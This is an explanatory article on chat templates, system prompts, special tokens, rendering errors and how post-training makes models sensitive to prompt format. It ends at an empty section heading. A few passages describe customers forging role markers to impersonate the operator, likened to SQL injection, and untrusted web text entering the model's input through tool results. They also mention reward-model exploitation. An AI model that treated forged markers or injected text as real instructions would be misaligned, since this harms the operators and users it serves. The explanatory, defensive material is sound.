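# Prompt formats and system prompts in the post-training and release of language models

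## Messages, chat templates and post-training

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software around the network picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, building the reply one token at a time. The network has only one input sequence, which contains both the customer's question and the instructions of the company that runs the service. Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models and maintains software for running them, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that the key to understanding chat models is that all language models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat.

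A conversation therefore has to reach the model as text that identifies the speakers. A *chat template* is the rule that turns a list of messages into one sequence, with markers showing who wrote each message and where it begins and ends. The first message is often a *system prompt*, which the model's provider or an application developer adds to set context and rules for the whole conversation. The two are easy to confuse because users rarely see either. Raschka, who writes guides for engineers training language models, treats the system prompt as content and the template as the rule for encoding that content and its role. Changing the template can alter the boundaries of every message, even if the wording of the system prompt stays the same.

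A model responds to role marks and follows a system prompt only as far as it has been trained to. Most of that training is *post-training*, which covers all training after the first long pass over general text.

### One conversation as the model receives it

Suppose a garden shop puts an assistant on its website. The shop's developer writes a system prompt: "You answer questions about orders. Politely decline anything else." A customer asks, "Has order 4417 shipped?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, it left our warehouse on Tuesday."

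The developer's program stores this as a list of three messages, each with a role field and a content field. The first message has the role "system" and contains the rule about orders. The second has the role "user" and contains the question, and the third has the role "assistant" and contains the reply. The program sends such lists to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software make requests of another. OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* describes the typical order as a system message followed by alternating user and assistant messages, though the API does not require this order.

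A template converts the list of messages into a single sequence before the model receives it. The best-known format is ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. In ChatML, a start marker opens every message and an end marker closes it. Both are *special tokens*, vocabulary entries used for structure rather than ordinary prose. The role follows the start marker as a plain word, followed by a line break and the content. The table shows the parts of the shop's conversation in the order the model receives them.

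| Position | Piece of the sequence | Kind | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | Special token | Template |
| 2 | The word "system" and a line break | Ordinary text | Template, from the role field |
| 3 | The rule about orders | Ordinary text | The shop's developer |
| 4 | End marker and a line break | Special token, then text | Template |
| 5 | Start marker, the word "user", a line break | Special token, then text | Template |
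| 6 | The question about order 4417 | Ordinary text | The customer |
| 7 | End marker and a line break | Special token, then text | Template |
| 8 | Start marker, the word "assistant", a line break | Special token, then text | Template |
| 9 | The reply | Ordinary text | The model |
| 10 | End marker | Special token | The model |

The template adds the eighth piece before the model generates anything, to mark whose turn it is. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. The model then generates the reply and, if training has gone well, the end marker. The surrounding software stops generation when it detects this marker. When the customer asks something else, the program renders the whole list again with the first reply included.

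The markers need to be special tokens because users can type anything. If a program pastes everything into one plain string, a customer can forge a message from the shop by typing the characters that spell a marker. OpenAI's ChatML document (copy posted by edwardzjl, 2023, as *openai's chat markup language*) compared this to SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. OpenAI saw ChatML as a chance to reduce and eventually solve such injections, because the format shows the model where each piece of text came from. Whether it does so depends on how the model is trained to use the markers.

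### Who writes what

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, names an author for each message role. OpenAI writes system messages, application developers write developer messages, and end users write user messages. The user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model. The model generates assistant messages, and programs generate tool messages.

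The developer role was added later. In the first edition of the same document, OpenAI (2024) described it as the role "formerly" called "system". The garden shop's rule, a system message in the ChatML of 2023, would thus be a developer message in OpenAI's newer scheme, where it ranks below anything OpenAI adds. Many other formats still have one system role for both kinds of message, and the term "system prompt" commonly covers both.

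Neither the system prompt nor the model's parameters contain information about what happened to order 4417 on Tuesday. In a working shop, the developer's message would also list a lookup tool and explain how to call it. The model would first generate a message addressed to that tool, the shop's software would run the lookup and append the result in a tool message, and the model would then continue from the longer sequence. The tool's text is in the same sequence as the shop's rule and the customer's question, although neither the shop nor the customer wrote it. If the tool fetches web pages, anyone may have written that text.

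Roles are labels that an application attaches, and they do not prove who wrote a message. According to the 2025 *Model Spec*, the application always sets the role of a message, while the model generates the content of its own messages and controls when its turn ends. A developer may submit assistant messages that the model never produced. The model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. OpenAI may insert system messages without the developer's knowledge, and users typically see only their own messages, the replies and some tool traffic.

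OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the division of labour is largely unchanged: OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

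Whether a conversation has a system prompt, and who writes it, depends on how a person reaches the model. In a consumer app, the provider writes it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a prompt that gives up-to-date information, such as the company's current products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, where developers write their own system prompt or send none. Two people can therefore get different behaviour from the same parameters on the same day, because the model received instructions in one conversation that it did not receive in the other.

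As the provider, OpenAI always writes the system messages in ChatGPT, and it sometimes acts as developer too. Outsiders also act as developers when they build "custom GPTs", assistants that consist largely of a system prompt. Because the provider's own text has so much influence in a consumer product, OpenAI committed in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

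### From pretraining to an assistant

Developers first pretrain the network on a very large corpus of web pages, books and code, adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has no fixed role in a conversation. Given the words "Has order 4417 shipped?", it continues with whatever tends to follow such words in its corpus. That may be an answer, but it may equally be a second customer with the same complaint, or the next ten questions from a help page. Even when a base model does answer, it may continue past the answer and write the customer's thanks.

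Users of early models put several worked examples before a question so that the natural continuation was an answer. In a study of how reliably models follow system prompts, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe this method as fragile and say that training models directly on instructions replaced it.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the most direct form of such training. People, or another model, write example conversations like the shop's. The template renders each one, and training raises the probability of the assistant's words given everything before them. Raschka notes that many pipelines score the model only on the response, so the system and user text serves as context but the model does not learn to produce it. The end marker is part of the response, so the model also learns where to stop. The model can learn that a rule at the top of a conversation governs what comes below if the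 examples include system prompts and responses that obey them, but it has little to learn this from if few examples do.

SFT requires someone to write a good answer. It is often easier to say which of two answers is better, and preference training makes use of such judgements. For the garden shop, one candidate reply might give the shipping date at once and another might give it after a paragraph of greetings. A person marks the first as better, and thousands of such choices become training data. There are two common ways of using them:

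- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The chat model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise training can end up at strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.
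- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the reward model. It takes the stored pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the point of comparison.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces human judgement with a program. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding task it runs tests. For the shop, it could check whether the model looked up the right order. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that passed. This suits long tasks with many tool calls, since the check can run at the end. But the reward covers only what the program checks, so a reply with the right date and an insulting tone would pass unless someone had written a check for tone.

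Laboratories mix and repeat these stages, which share a format. After pretraining, the model normally receives prompts in rendered form, with the same markers in the same places, so it learns nearly everything about being an assistant in the presence of those markers. The choice of markers is arbitrary, and two chat models built on the same base model can use different ones. Mu and colleagues liken the system prompt's authority to privilege in computing, where an administrator's command outranks an ordinary user's, but nobody programs this authority directly. The model learns it in post-training from examples and rewards, and can therefore get it wrong.

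### The system message since 2023

Before 2023, developers sent OpenAI's models plain text and got a continuation back. On 1 March 2023, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023) reported that the model behind ChatGPT had become available to outside software. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* told developers that they would now send a sequence of messages instead, and mentioned in an aside that the model still received tokens, in a new raw format called ChatML. The next day, Rickard's *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (2023) observed that developers could not use the format directly. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, written for customers who used the same model through Microsoft, added that OpenAI had trained it on the special tokens that separate the parts of a prompt, and that the opening system message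 served to "prime" it.

System messages had little effect at first. The sample in OpenAI's ChatML document told the model that it was ChatGPT, asked for concise answers and gave two dates. The document, in the copy by edwardzjl, said that OpenAI had so far trained on only "a few system messages", and that the models paid much more attention to examples in user messages. It advised developers whose system message had no effect to try the same instructions in a user message. A contributor to the forum thread *The role of system prompts* quoted a similar warning from OpenAI's API documentation about the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another thread, *System message*, developers traded workarounds such as repeating the system message every so often, and one wished for a setting that would give it more weight. Such a setting could not have done much for a model trained on so few system messages,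 and OpenAI's stated remedy was to train later models on more of them.

The system role spread to open models within the year, but the format spread unevenly. Hugging Face's post *Chat Templates* (October 2023) found models in use with "wildly different formatting" and judged it too late to impose a single standard. It called ChatML the closest thing to a standard and recommended it for new models, partly because its roles are plain words, which makes new ones easy to add. It also listed the system role as optional. PyTorch's *ChatMLFormat*, a documentation page for a training library, describes ChatML as the default format of Hugging Face's models, which suggests more uniformity than Hugging Face's own post does.

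Mu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that system prompts had grown from a "sparsely documented feature" of one company's API into a general means of controlling models. Many open and proprietary models supported them, and there was some agreement that they should hold instructions that apply throughout a conversation and override whatever conflicts with them. Developers used them for background information, output formats, personalities, content policies and safety measures. Few companies had shared details of the data used to train models to follow system prompts, and even Meta's reports on its open Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave only an outline, so outsiders have had to rely on experiments.

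Those experiments address two questions. The first is how a model learns to interpret the format and the system prompt during training, and how far its behaviour depends on them. The second is what happens to that behaviour after release, when other people render the template, rewrite the system prompt or leave it out.

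## How chat templates differ and where rendering fails

Developers of chat models choose their own markers, so software that runs many models needs each model's template in a form it can execute. Hugging Face at first wrote one format for each family of models into its library, so every model built on Meta's LLaMA got the same format, even if it had been trained with a different one. Since October 2023, templates have instead come with individual models, as small programs stored alongside the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens and replaces each with a number, its token ID. Hugging Face had considered a simpler scheme, a list of prefixes and suffixes for each role, but several existing models did not fit it.

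### From a list of messages to tokens

Developers write these programs in Jinja, a language for filling in text templates. A Jinja template can loop over the messages, test their roles and print text around them. Rendering the garden shop's conversation takes five steps:

1. The shop's software passes the list of messages to a function named `apply_chat_template`, together with any tool definitions and settings.
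2. The function runs the template, which prints the messages and their markers as one string.
3. If the setting `add_generation_prompt` is on, the template also prints the opening of the assistant's turn, known as the *generation prompt*.
4. The tokenizer converts the finished string into token IDs. It should replace each special marker with a single ID.
5. The network receives the IDs. The list of messages, with its role fields, stays behind in the shop's software.

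Hugging Face advises rendering training examples without the generation prompt because they already contain the reply. The prompt is also left out when the model is meant to continue a reply that the application has begun. For instance, the application may supply the first characters of a data record so that the rest follows in the same form. A different setting leaves the last message open for this purpose.

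Some software skips the string. The mistral-common library from Mistral AI, a French developer of open models, encodes each message separately and joins the results with the IDs of the markers, as the company's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains. This should give the same IDs as encoding the whole string, but sometimes it does not.

### The shop's conversation in four more formats

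The table shows the shop's first exchange in four formats other than ChatML. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents the Llama formats, and OpenAI (2025) documents Harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

| Format | Pieces in order |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Start token; opening instruction marker; the rule about orders between two system markers; the question; closing instruction marker; the reply; end token |
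| Llama 3 | Start token; header "system", the rule, end-of-turn token; header "user", the question, end-of-turn token; header "assistant", the reply, end-of-turn token |
| Mistral, third tokenizer version | Start token; opening instruction marker; the rule, a blank line and the question; closing instruction marker; the reply; end token |
| Harmony | Header "system", general information, end token; header "developer", the rule, end token; header "user", the question, end token; header "assistant" with the channel "final", the reply, return token |

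Llama 2 puts the system prompt inside the user's turn, in its own markers between the instruction markers that enclose the question. Llama 3 gives the system prompt a separate turn with its own header. The two also begin replies differently. Hugging Face mentions Llama as a model with no generation prompt, which is true of Llama 2, where the reply directly follows the closing instruction marker. For Llama 3, Meta states that the prompt must end with the assistant header.

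Mistral AI's first models had no specific method for system prompts. Its library put the system text in front of the first user message, followed by two line breaks. With the second and third versions of the tokenizer, the library put it in front of the *last* user message by default, though developers can change this. When the shop's customer asks a second question, the rule therefore moves from the first question to the second, and the first reply follows a question without the rule.

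Mistral AI introduced separate markers for the system prompt in a later format. The *Model Card for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411* describes stronger support for system prompts as a response to user feedback and recommends always including one, however short. Meta also changed its format between Llama 3 and Llama 4. The headers are similar, but the tokens have new names, so a program with the old markers hard-coded would render every turn incorrectly.

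### Models without a system role

Google's early Gemma models have only two roles, user and model. *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put system-level instructions in the user's prompt. In *tokenizer chat_template has no role system*, the user wnma3mz asked whether omitting the system role was a better design. A member of the Gemma team replied that it was neither better nor worse, but had simplified the team's own pipeline a little. Google has since added a system role, which *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists among the new control tokens.

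Software differs in how it handles a system message when a model has no place for one. Gemma 2's template stops with the error "System role not supported", as sbhctashi found in *Error*. The Jinja templates in Mistral AI's *Tokenization* also raise an error for any role except user and assistant, but mistral-common accepts the same messages and folds the system text into a user message. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, also folds it in. According to a comment in its code, in *Add mistral-v1, mistral-v3, mistral-v3-tekken and mistral-v7 chat template types*, the text goes into the first message without system markers.

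An error at least lets the shop's developer decide what to do. Folding the system message into the user turn is more convenient, but it removes the boundary between the shop's text and the customer's. The developer's program still shows a system message and a user message, while the model receives one user turn that begins with a rule about orders, and only the wording suggests that two people wrote it.

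### System text that the template adds

A template can also insert system text that nobody wrote for the conversation. If the first message does not have the system role, the template of Alibaba's Qwen2, which Hugging Face prints in the documentation of its training library TRL, adds the system message "You are a helpful assistant." A list containing only a user's "Hi!" therefore becomes two turns. Qwen2.5 had a longer default that also named the model and its maker.

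Omitting the system prompt is thus different from sending an empty one. Qwen2's template inserts a default sentence if the message list has no system message, but produces an empty system turn if the system message is empty. A developer who writes a prompt replaces the default, including anything useful in it. Researchers who compare a model "with and without a system prompt" may be comparing two system prompts, unless they have checked the rendered text.

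Default prompts commonly help a model answer questions such as "Who are you?" Alibaba dropped the default prompt in Qwen3, but the model can still name its maker, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). Other templates add facts, as in Meta's example for Llama 3.1, where two lines with the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date come before the developer's text. According to Hugging Face's *Template writing*, a template can look up the date when it runs, so the same list of messages can produce different tokens on different days.

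### Tools and reasoning in newer templates

Templates have grown as models have taken on more tasks, and some now exceed a hundred lines. One addition is the description of tools. Developers usually describe tools in JSON Schema, a standard data format, but models learn different notations in training. Command-R, for example, learned from tool definitions written as Python function headers. Its template converts JSON Schema descriptions into these headers, so a developer does not need to know which notation the model learned.

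Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, so their templates need further rules. The template for QwQ, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, always opens a reasoning block in the generation prompt, so the model always reasons. Qwen3 has a setting called `enable_thinking`. When a developer turns it off, the template starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, including the opening and closing tags, so the model continues from a point where the reasoning already appears to be over. When the setting is on, which NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* describes as the default, the template omits the block and the model can generate its own.

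So the switch changes only the prompt, and how well it works depends on how well training has taught the model to continue from an empty reasoning block. In Gemma 4, a token in the system turn enables reasoning, but Google reports that the larger models occasionally produce a reasoning block without it. Google's suggested fix is also to add an empty block.

Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, also has effort levels. At the default level, "xhigh", the template adds a paragraph asking for careful checking. At "low" it adds a request for brief thinking, and at "medium" it adds nothing. In *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, scchow quotes both instructions and offers a modified template that defaults to "medium", arguing that the official default often uses up the token budget before the model answers. Willison (2026), a programmer who reads chat templates to find out what new models can do, called "xhigh"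 "a hilarious default" and found that Qwen3.8 used up a limit of 8,192 tokens while thinking about mundane problems. Willison also found that the template for Tencent's Hy4 sets the effort to "high" unless the developer chooses otherwise.

The names of these levels can also cause failures. A user who proposed a correction on Qwen's model page reported that the coding program Claude Code sends the level "high" by default. The Qwen3.8 template did not recognise that word and raised an error, so every request failed.

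### What happens to earlier reasoning

Most templates for reasoning models also edit the conversation history. Qwen3's template finds the latest message that a user wrote, ignoring tool results. It keeps the reasoning in assistant messages after that point and removes it from earlier ones. The model can therefore still read its plan while it looks up order 4417, but the template removes the plan once the customer asks something new.

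This saves space and keeps old reasoning out of new tasks, but a new message can then change how old messages render. Software that runs models normally saves its computation for the start of a sequence and reuses it as the conversation grows. If the template changes an earlier reply, the software has to repeat the work from that reply onwards. This can also cause problems in training. TRL's method for reinforcement learning with tools requires the earlier text to stay the same when a tool result is appended, which the Qwen3 template does not guarantee. TRL therefore substitutes a patched template that always keeps the reasoning, so the model is trained on histories that Alibaba's own template would not produce.

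Alibaba has since changed its approach, and Qwen3.8 keeps earlier reasoning by default, according to the settings on *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page from the hosting company FriendliAI. Google's instructions for Gemma 4 are closer to Qwen3's rule. Developers must remove reasoning between ordinary turns but keep it between tool calls within a turn. In a June 2026 report, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, a user suspects that Gemma 4's template causes word-for-word repetition by putting earlier reasoning back into the prompt. The fault would appear only over several tool calls, so a benchmark of single questions would miss it.

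### Harmony's roles and channels

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the Harmony format and warns that the models do not work correctly without it. A Harmony message has a header and content, separated by a special token. The header names one of five roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

The system message holds little of what other formats put in the system prompt. It contains a fixed sentence identifying the model as ChatGPT, two dates, the reasoning level and a list of valid channels. OpenAI advises developers to keep closely to this text and to put everything else, even a new name for the assistant, in the developer message, so the shop's rule about orders belongs there. A developer who moves the shop from a ChatML model to gpt-oss and leaves the rule in the system message has put it where other information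 appeared during training.

Assistant messages also carry a *channel*, a label that separates text for the user from text for other purposes. The shop's order lookup uses all three channels:

- The model first writes its reasoning on the *analysis* channel and closes the message with an ordinary end token.
- It then writes a message on the *commentary* channel. The header names the lookup function as the recipient, and the content gives the order number. A call token ends the message, and the surrounding software stops generation.
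- The shop's software runs the lookup and appends a message with the function's name as its role. It then opens another assistant turn, and the model writes its answer on the *final* channel, followed by a return token.

Channels matter for safety because OpenAI did not train the reasoning to the same standards as the final answer. OpenAI says the analysis channel may contain harmful content and tells developers not to show it to users. Software that ignores the channel label would show that reasoning to the shop's customer as part of the reply.

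Harmony's rule for the history resembles Qwen3's. The software drops the reasoning after a final answer but passes it back during a series of tool calls. It must also replace the return token at the end of a stored answer with an ordinary end token, although training examples should end with the return token. XTuner, a fine-tuning library, applies the same rule to training conversations, according to its *Chat Template Description*. It removes all reasoning but the last and by default trains only on the last reply. Training on the earlier replies, which no longer include their reasoning, would teach the model to answer without thinking first.

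### Rendering errors

Software can get any of these rules wrong and produce a sequence that differs from the one in training. The table lists five common errors. The symptoms come largely from Raschka, who also mentions models that repeat the user's words or ignore the system message.

| Error | Usual cause | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated start token | The template prints a start token and the tokenizer adds another | Odd continuations, sometimes an empty reply |
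| Missing generation prompt | The software leaves the setting off when it asks for a reply | The model continues the customer's message |
| Marker split into ordinary pieces | The tokenizer has no entry for the marker, or encodes it as plain text | Role markers appear in the reply, or the model answers in the wrong role |
| Changed whitespace | The template or the joining step adds or loses a space or line break | Small, repeatable losses in quality or formatting |
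| Wrong end-of-turn token | The software waits for a different token from the one the model learned to produce | The reply runs on into an invented customer turn, or stops early |

A prompt can end up with two start tokens when a developer renders the conversation to text and tokenizes it in a separate call. Hugging Face recommends doing both in one call, or telling the second call not to add special tokens. The start token can also be missing. The user report *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* shows a Gemma 4 template, supplied for the program Ollama, that adds the start token only if there is a system message, although the model file itself contained the correct version of the template.

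The same marker text can be encoded as one token or several. Mistral AI's first tokenizer treated instruction markers as ordinary text and split them into pieces. From the second version on, they were single control tokens with the IDs 3 and 4. A model trained on those IDs has learned to treat them as boundaries. If the same characters are split into several tokens, the model receives different input from what it was trained on.

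*Whitespace.* hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* shows how identical text can produce different tokens. In its example, a training program encoded the word "Ok" with a line break, encoded a ChatML start marker separately, and joined the results to get the IDs 6504, 13 and 32001, where 13 is the line break. A server joined the same pieces as text before encoding them, and the tokenizer returned only 6504 and 32001. The line break token was therefore in every training example but missing from every request. Similarly, the opening bracket of Llama 2's instruction marker became token 518 in one program and 29961 in another, because a space preceded it in only one of them.

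Mistral AI's early tokenizers added a space each time they encoded a piece of text, and users of its first models got better results after adjusting the whitespace in the published templates. A later llama.cpp fix, *llama : one-off chat template fix for Mistral-Small-2503*, concerned a single space after the marker that opens the system prompt. Jinja also prints the line breaks and indentation around its own commands unless the template author suppresses them. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* said developers had to reproduce that model's format exactly, whereas Raschka thinks a robust model may tolerate some variation. Even when an accidental difference does little harm, it brings no benefit, so the two positions are compatible as advice.

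Llama 3 ends its replies with an end-of-turn token and has a separate end-of-text token, so software that checks only for end-of-text misses the end of the reply. With the Harmony format, a program that stops at the first ordinary end token can stop too early, after the reasoning but before the answer.

Any of these errors can occur without an error message, because the network accepts any sequence of IDs from its vocabulary, up to its maximum length. This includes a prompt with two start tokens. The output is usually fluent, and on an easy question it may be correct. Hugging Face therefore calls a wrong format a "silent error" and warns that the cause is very difficult to trace.

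The errors that do appear, such as Gemma 2's rejection of system messages and Qwen3.8's rejection of "high", come from checks that a template's author wrote. Those checks examine the messages and settings before the tokenizer runs, so they cannot detect a lost line break or a split marker. Even a correct template can produce different text in different versions of Jinja, which exists in several programming languages. Hugging Face warns that these versions may print a list or record with different quotation marks. The Qwen repair project posted by scchow describes a worse problem in a C++ version, where one text-replacement command could silently delete a whole message.

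Developers therefore have to inspect the sequence itself. Raschka recommends printing the rendered text with every line break visible, then the token IDs around each boundary, and checking that start and end tokens appear where they should. The IDs are more reliable than the text because two prompts can look alike but differ as tokens. Raschka also advises using one rendering function for training, evaluation and serving, and storing a fixed version of the template with the model.

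## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make a model sensitive to format

Developers compute the losses and rewards of post-training on conversations that a template has already rendered, and this ties a model to its format.

### The loss on a rendered conversation

Let z be one rendered training conversation, a sequence of tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, including the markers. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make this loss small:

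L(z) = − Σₜ mₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to token t, given all the tokens before it. The *mask* mₜ is 1 for tokens that count towards the loss, usually only the assistant's, and 0 for the others. A token that counts adds nothing to the loss if the model was certain of it, and adds more as its probability falls.

Suppose the reply to the garden shop's customer is just "Yes." The probabilities in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

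| Piece of the sequence | Mask | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System turn with the rule about orders | 0 | Not counted | 0 |
| User turn with the question | 0 | Not counted | 0 |
| Start marker, the word "assistant", a line break | 0 | Not counted | 0 |
| "Yes" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "." | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| End marker | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The loss is about 3.2. The role markers add nothing to it directly, but every probability counted in the loss is conditional on them. Training raises the probability of "Yes" after this rule, this question and these markers, in this order. Rules and questions vary between training conversations, but the markers before a reply stay the same, so they become a very reliable sign that a reply comes next. The loss does not measure how well the model answers the same question in a different template. The model may still answer well, because similar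 sequences tend to produce similar outputs.

The end marker accounts for most of the loss in this example. A developer can easily leave it out of the mask, because it comes from the template, not the stored reply. The loss then drops to 0.9, and training still teaches the model to answer "Yes" but no longer raises the probability of stopping there. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a study of forged role markers, reports that base models, which have not been trained to end a reply, do not produce an end-of-turn token and run on to the token limit.

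### Chat markers before and after training

Each entry in the vocabulary has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. If a chat marker never appears in pretraining, its embedding keeps its random starting values. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the embeddings of the two Laguna models' chat markers stayed random until *midtraining*, a stage on selected data between pretraining and post-training. The smaller model then trained normally, but the mismatch between the new embeddings and the ordinary ones made the larger model's training unstable. The developers solved this by starting each marker from the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that make up its text. They then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps.

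Introducing the markers before SFT can cause other problems. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a midtraining test of instruction data with and without ChatML's special tokens. With the tokens, the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. Its score on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, fell from 32.89 to 18.91. With the template written in ordinary text, the scores were 46.02 and 29.65, so the special tokens caused most of the drop. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had started to put special tokens in its answers, which mainly disrupted the program that parsed them. The developers removed the template from midtraining and left the tokens for SFT.

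Chat markers can also make a base model fail. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish from chat-formatted prompts, and treats the chat format as a product of post-training. The model cannot fail on every such prompt, though, because the reinforcement learning experiments in *DUET* (2026) started from the same base model and put ChatML markers around each question.

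*Same Bytes, Different Authority* measures this more directly. In three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, it compares a role marker encoded as a single reserved token with the same characters split into ordinary tokens. None of the base models favoured the reserved token. Fine-tuning shifted all three towards it, but by very different amounts. The final preference ranged from 0.33 to 7.82 logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

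This dependence may also transfer with the fine-tuned parameters, though the evidence is limited. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes adding the parameter changes from one model's post-training to another base model, Nemotron-LD-8B. On 20 instruction-following prompts, the combined model scored 60.8 in the donor model's format and 17.9 in the Nemotron template, where 12 of the 20 outputs got stuck in loops. It still had the base model's untrained embeddings for Nemotron's markers, which may explain the loops.

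### Reinforcement learning samples under one template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the usual objective of reinforcement learning, which training tries to make as large as possible:

J(π) = E[R(q, o)] − β · KL(π(· | q) ‖ π₀(· | q))

The model π samples an answer o to a question q, and R is the reward for that answer. E is the average over questions and sampled answers. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a frozen reference model, π₀, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

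In RLHF, the KL penalty helps prevent the model from exploiting flaws in a learned reward model. When training on mathematics, researchers can check answers against a key instead of using a reward model, so they often set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0, as Liu and colleagues do.

The model's input is T(q), the question q formatted with template T, although the formula omits the template. The model samples its answer from π(· | T(q)), so the reward and the penalty both measure its behaviour under T.

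Suppose the model samples four answers to one question and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Liu and colleagues' method subtracts the average, 0.25, from each reward, which gives the correct answer a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. Training then makes the correct answer more likely after T(q) and the others less likely. If all four answers are wrong, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation leaves out answers the model would have given under another template.

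Improvement under other formats thus depends on generalisation, which the reward does not measure. Experiments often sample very few formats. In *DUET*, every prompt in training and evaluation is a single user message in the model's own template, without an added system message. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one fixed system prompt per subject, which demands an exact output format so that the rewards stay reliable. This makes good sense for scoring, but it leaves the trained model's behaviour under any other prompt untested. (Rewards can also depend on what the system prompt asks for, which a later section covers.)

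### How much of the gain is recovery from a bad template?

Liu and colleagues gave base models mathematics questions in three formats. Their "R1 template", from the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, describes a conversation in plain text, with instructions to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. Their "Qwen template" uses ChatML, with a system message containing instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The third format was the question alone.

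The first test used 500 questions to check whether models answered or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template, and adding one lowered their scores. The table gives average scores in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, with a conventional prompt of four worked examples for comparison.

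| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning in each of the three conditions. With a suitable set of training questions, all three ended near 40%. Under the R1 template this is a gain of about 32 points, but the untrained model had already scored 33.1% on bare questions, so about 25 of those points only reversed the drop the template had caused. Under the Qwen template, about 9 of the 16 points gained reversed a similar drop. Without a template, there was no drop to reverse, and reinforcement learning added about 7 points.

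Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template destroys ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, and they advise caution about crediting large gains to reinforcement learning alone. The mismatch also affected which training questions worked. Training on a narrow set of questions left the model with a lower final score under the R1 template. With the Qwen template, the easy questions of GSM8K gave the best result of all, presumably because the model needed little new knowledge.

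It is less clear why bare questions suit these models so well. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to answers, which would make a bare question the familiar format. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a common benchmark, the model completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newly released benchmark, the rate was zero for both models. Some of the apparent ability that a template suppresses may therefore be recall of published problems.

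Recall does not seem to fully explain the difference, though. On MinervaMath, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the truncated problems, it still scored 14.7% without the template and 9.2% with it.

Wu and colleagues agree that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 is adaptation to the template. They also trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards raised its performance beyond what the base model could reach, while random rewards brought no reliable improvement. So reinforcement learning can teach a model more than its template, but comparing a single score from before training with one from after is not enough to separate the two effects.

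### Benchmark scores with and without the chat template

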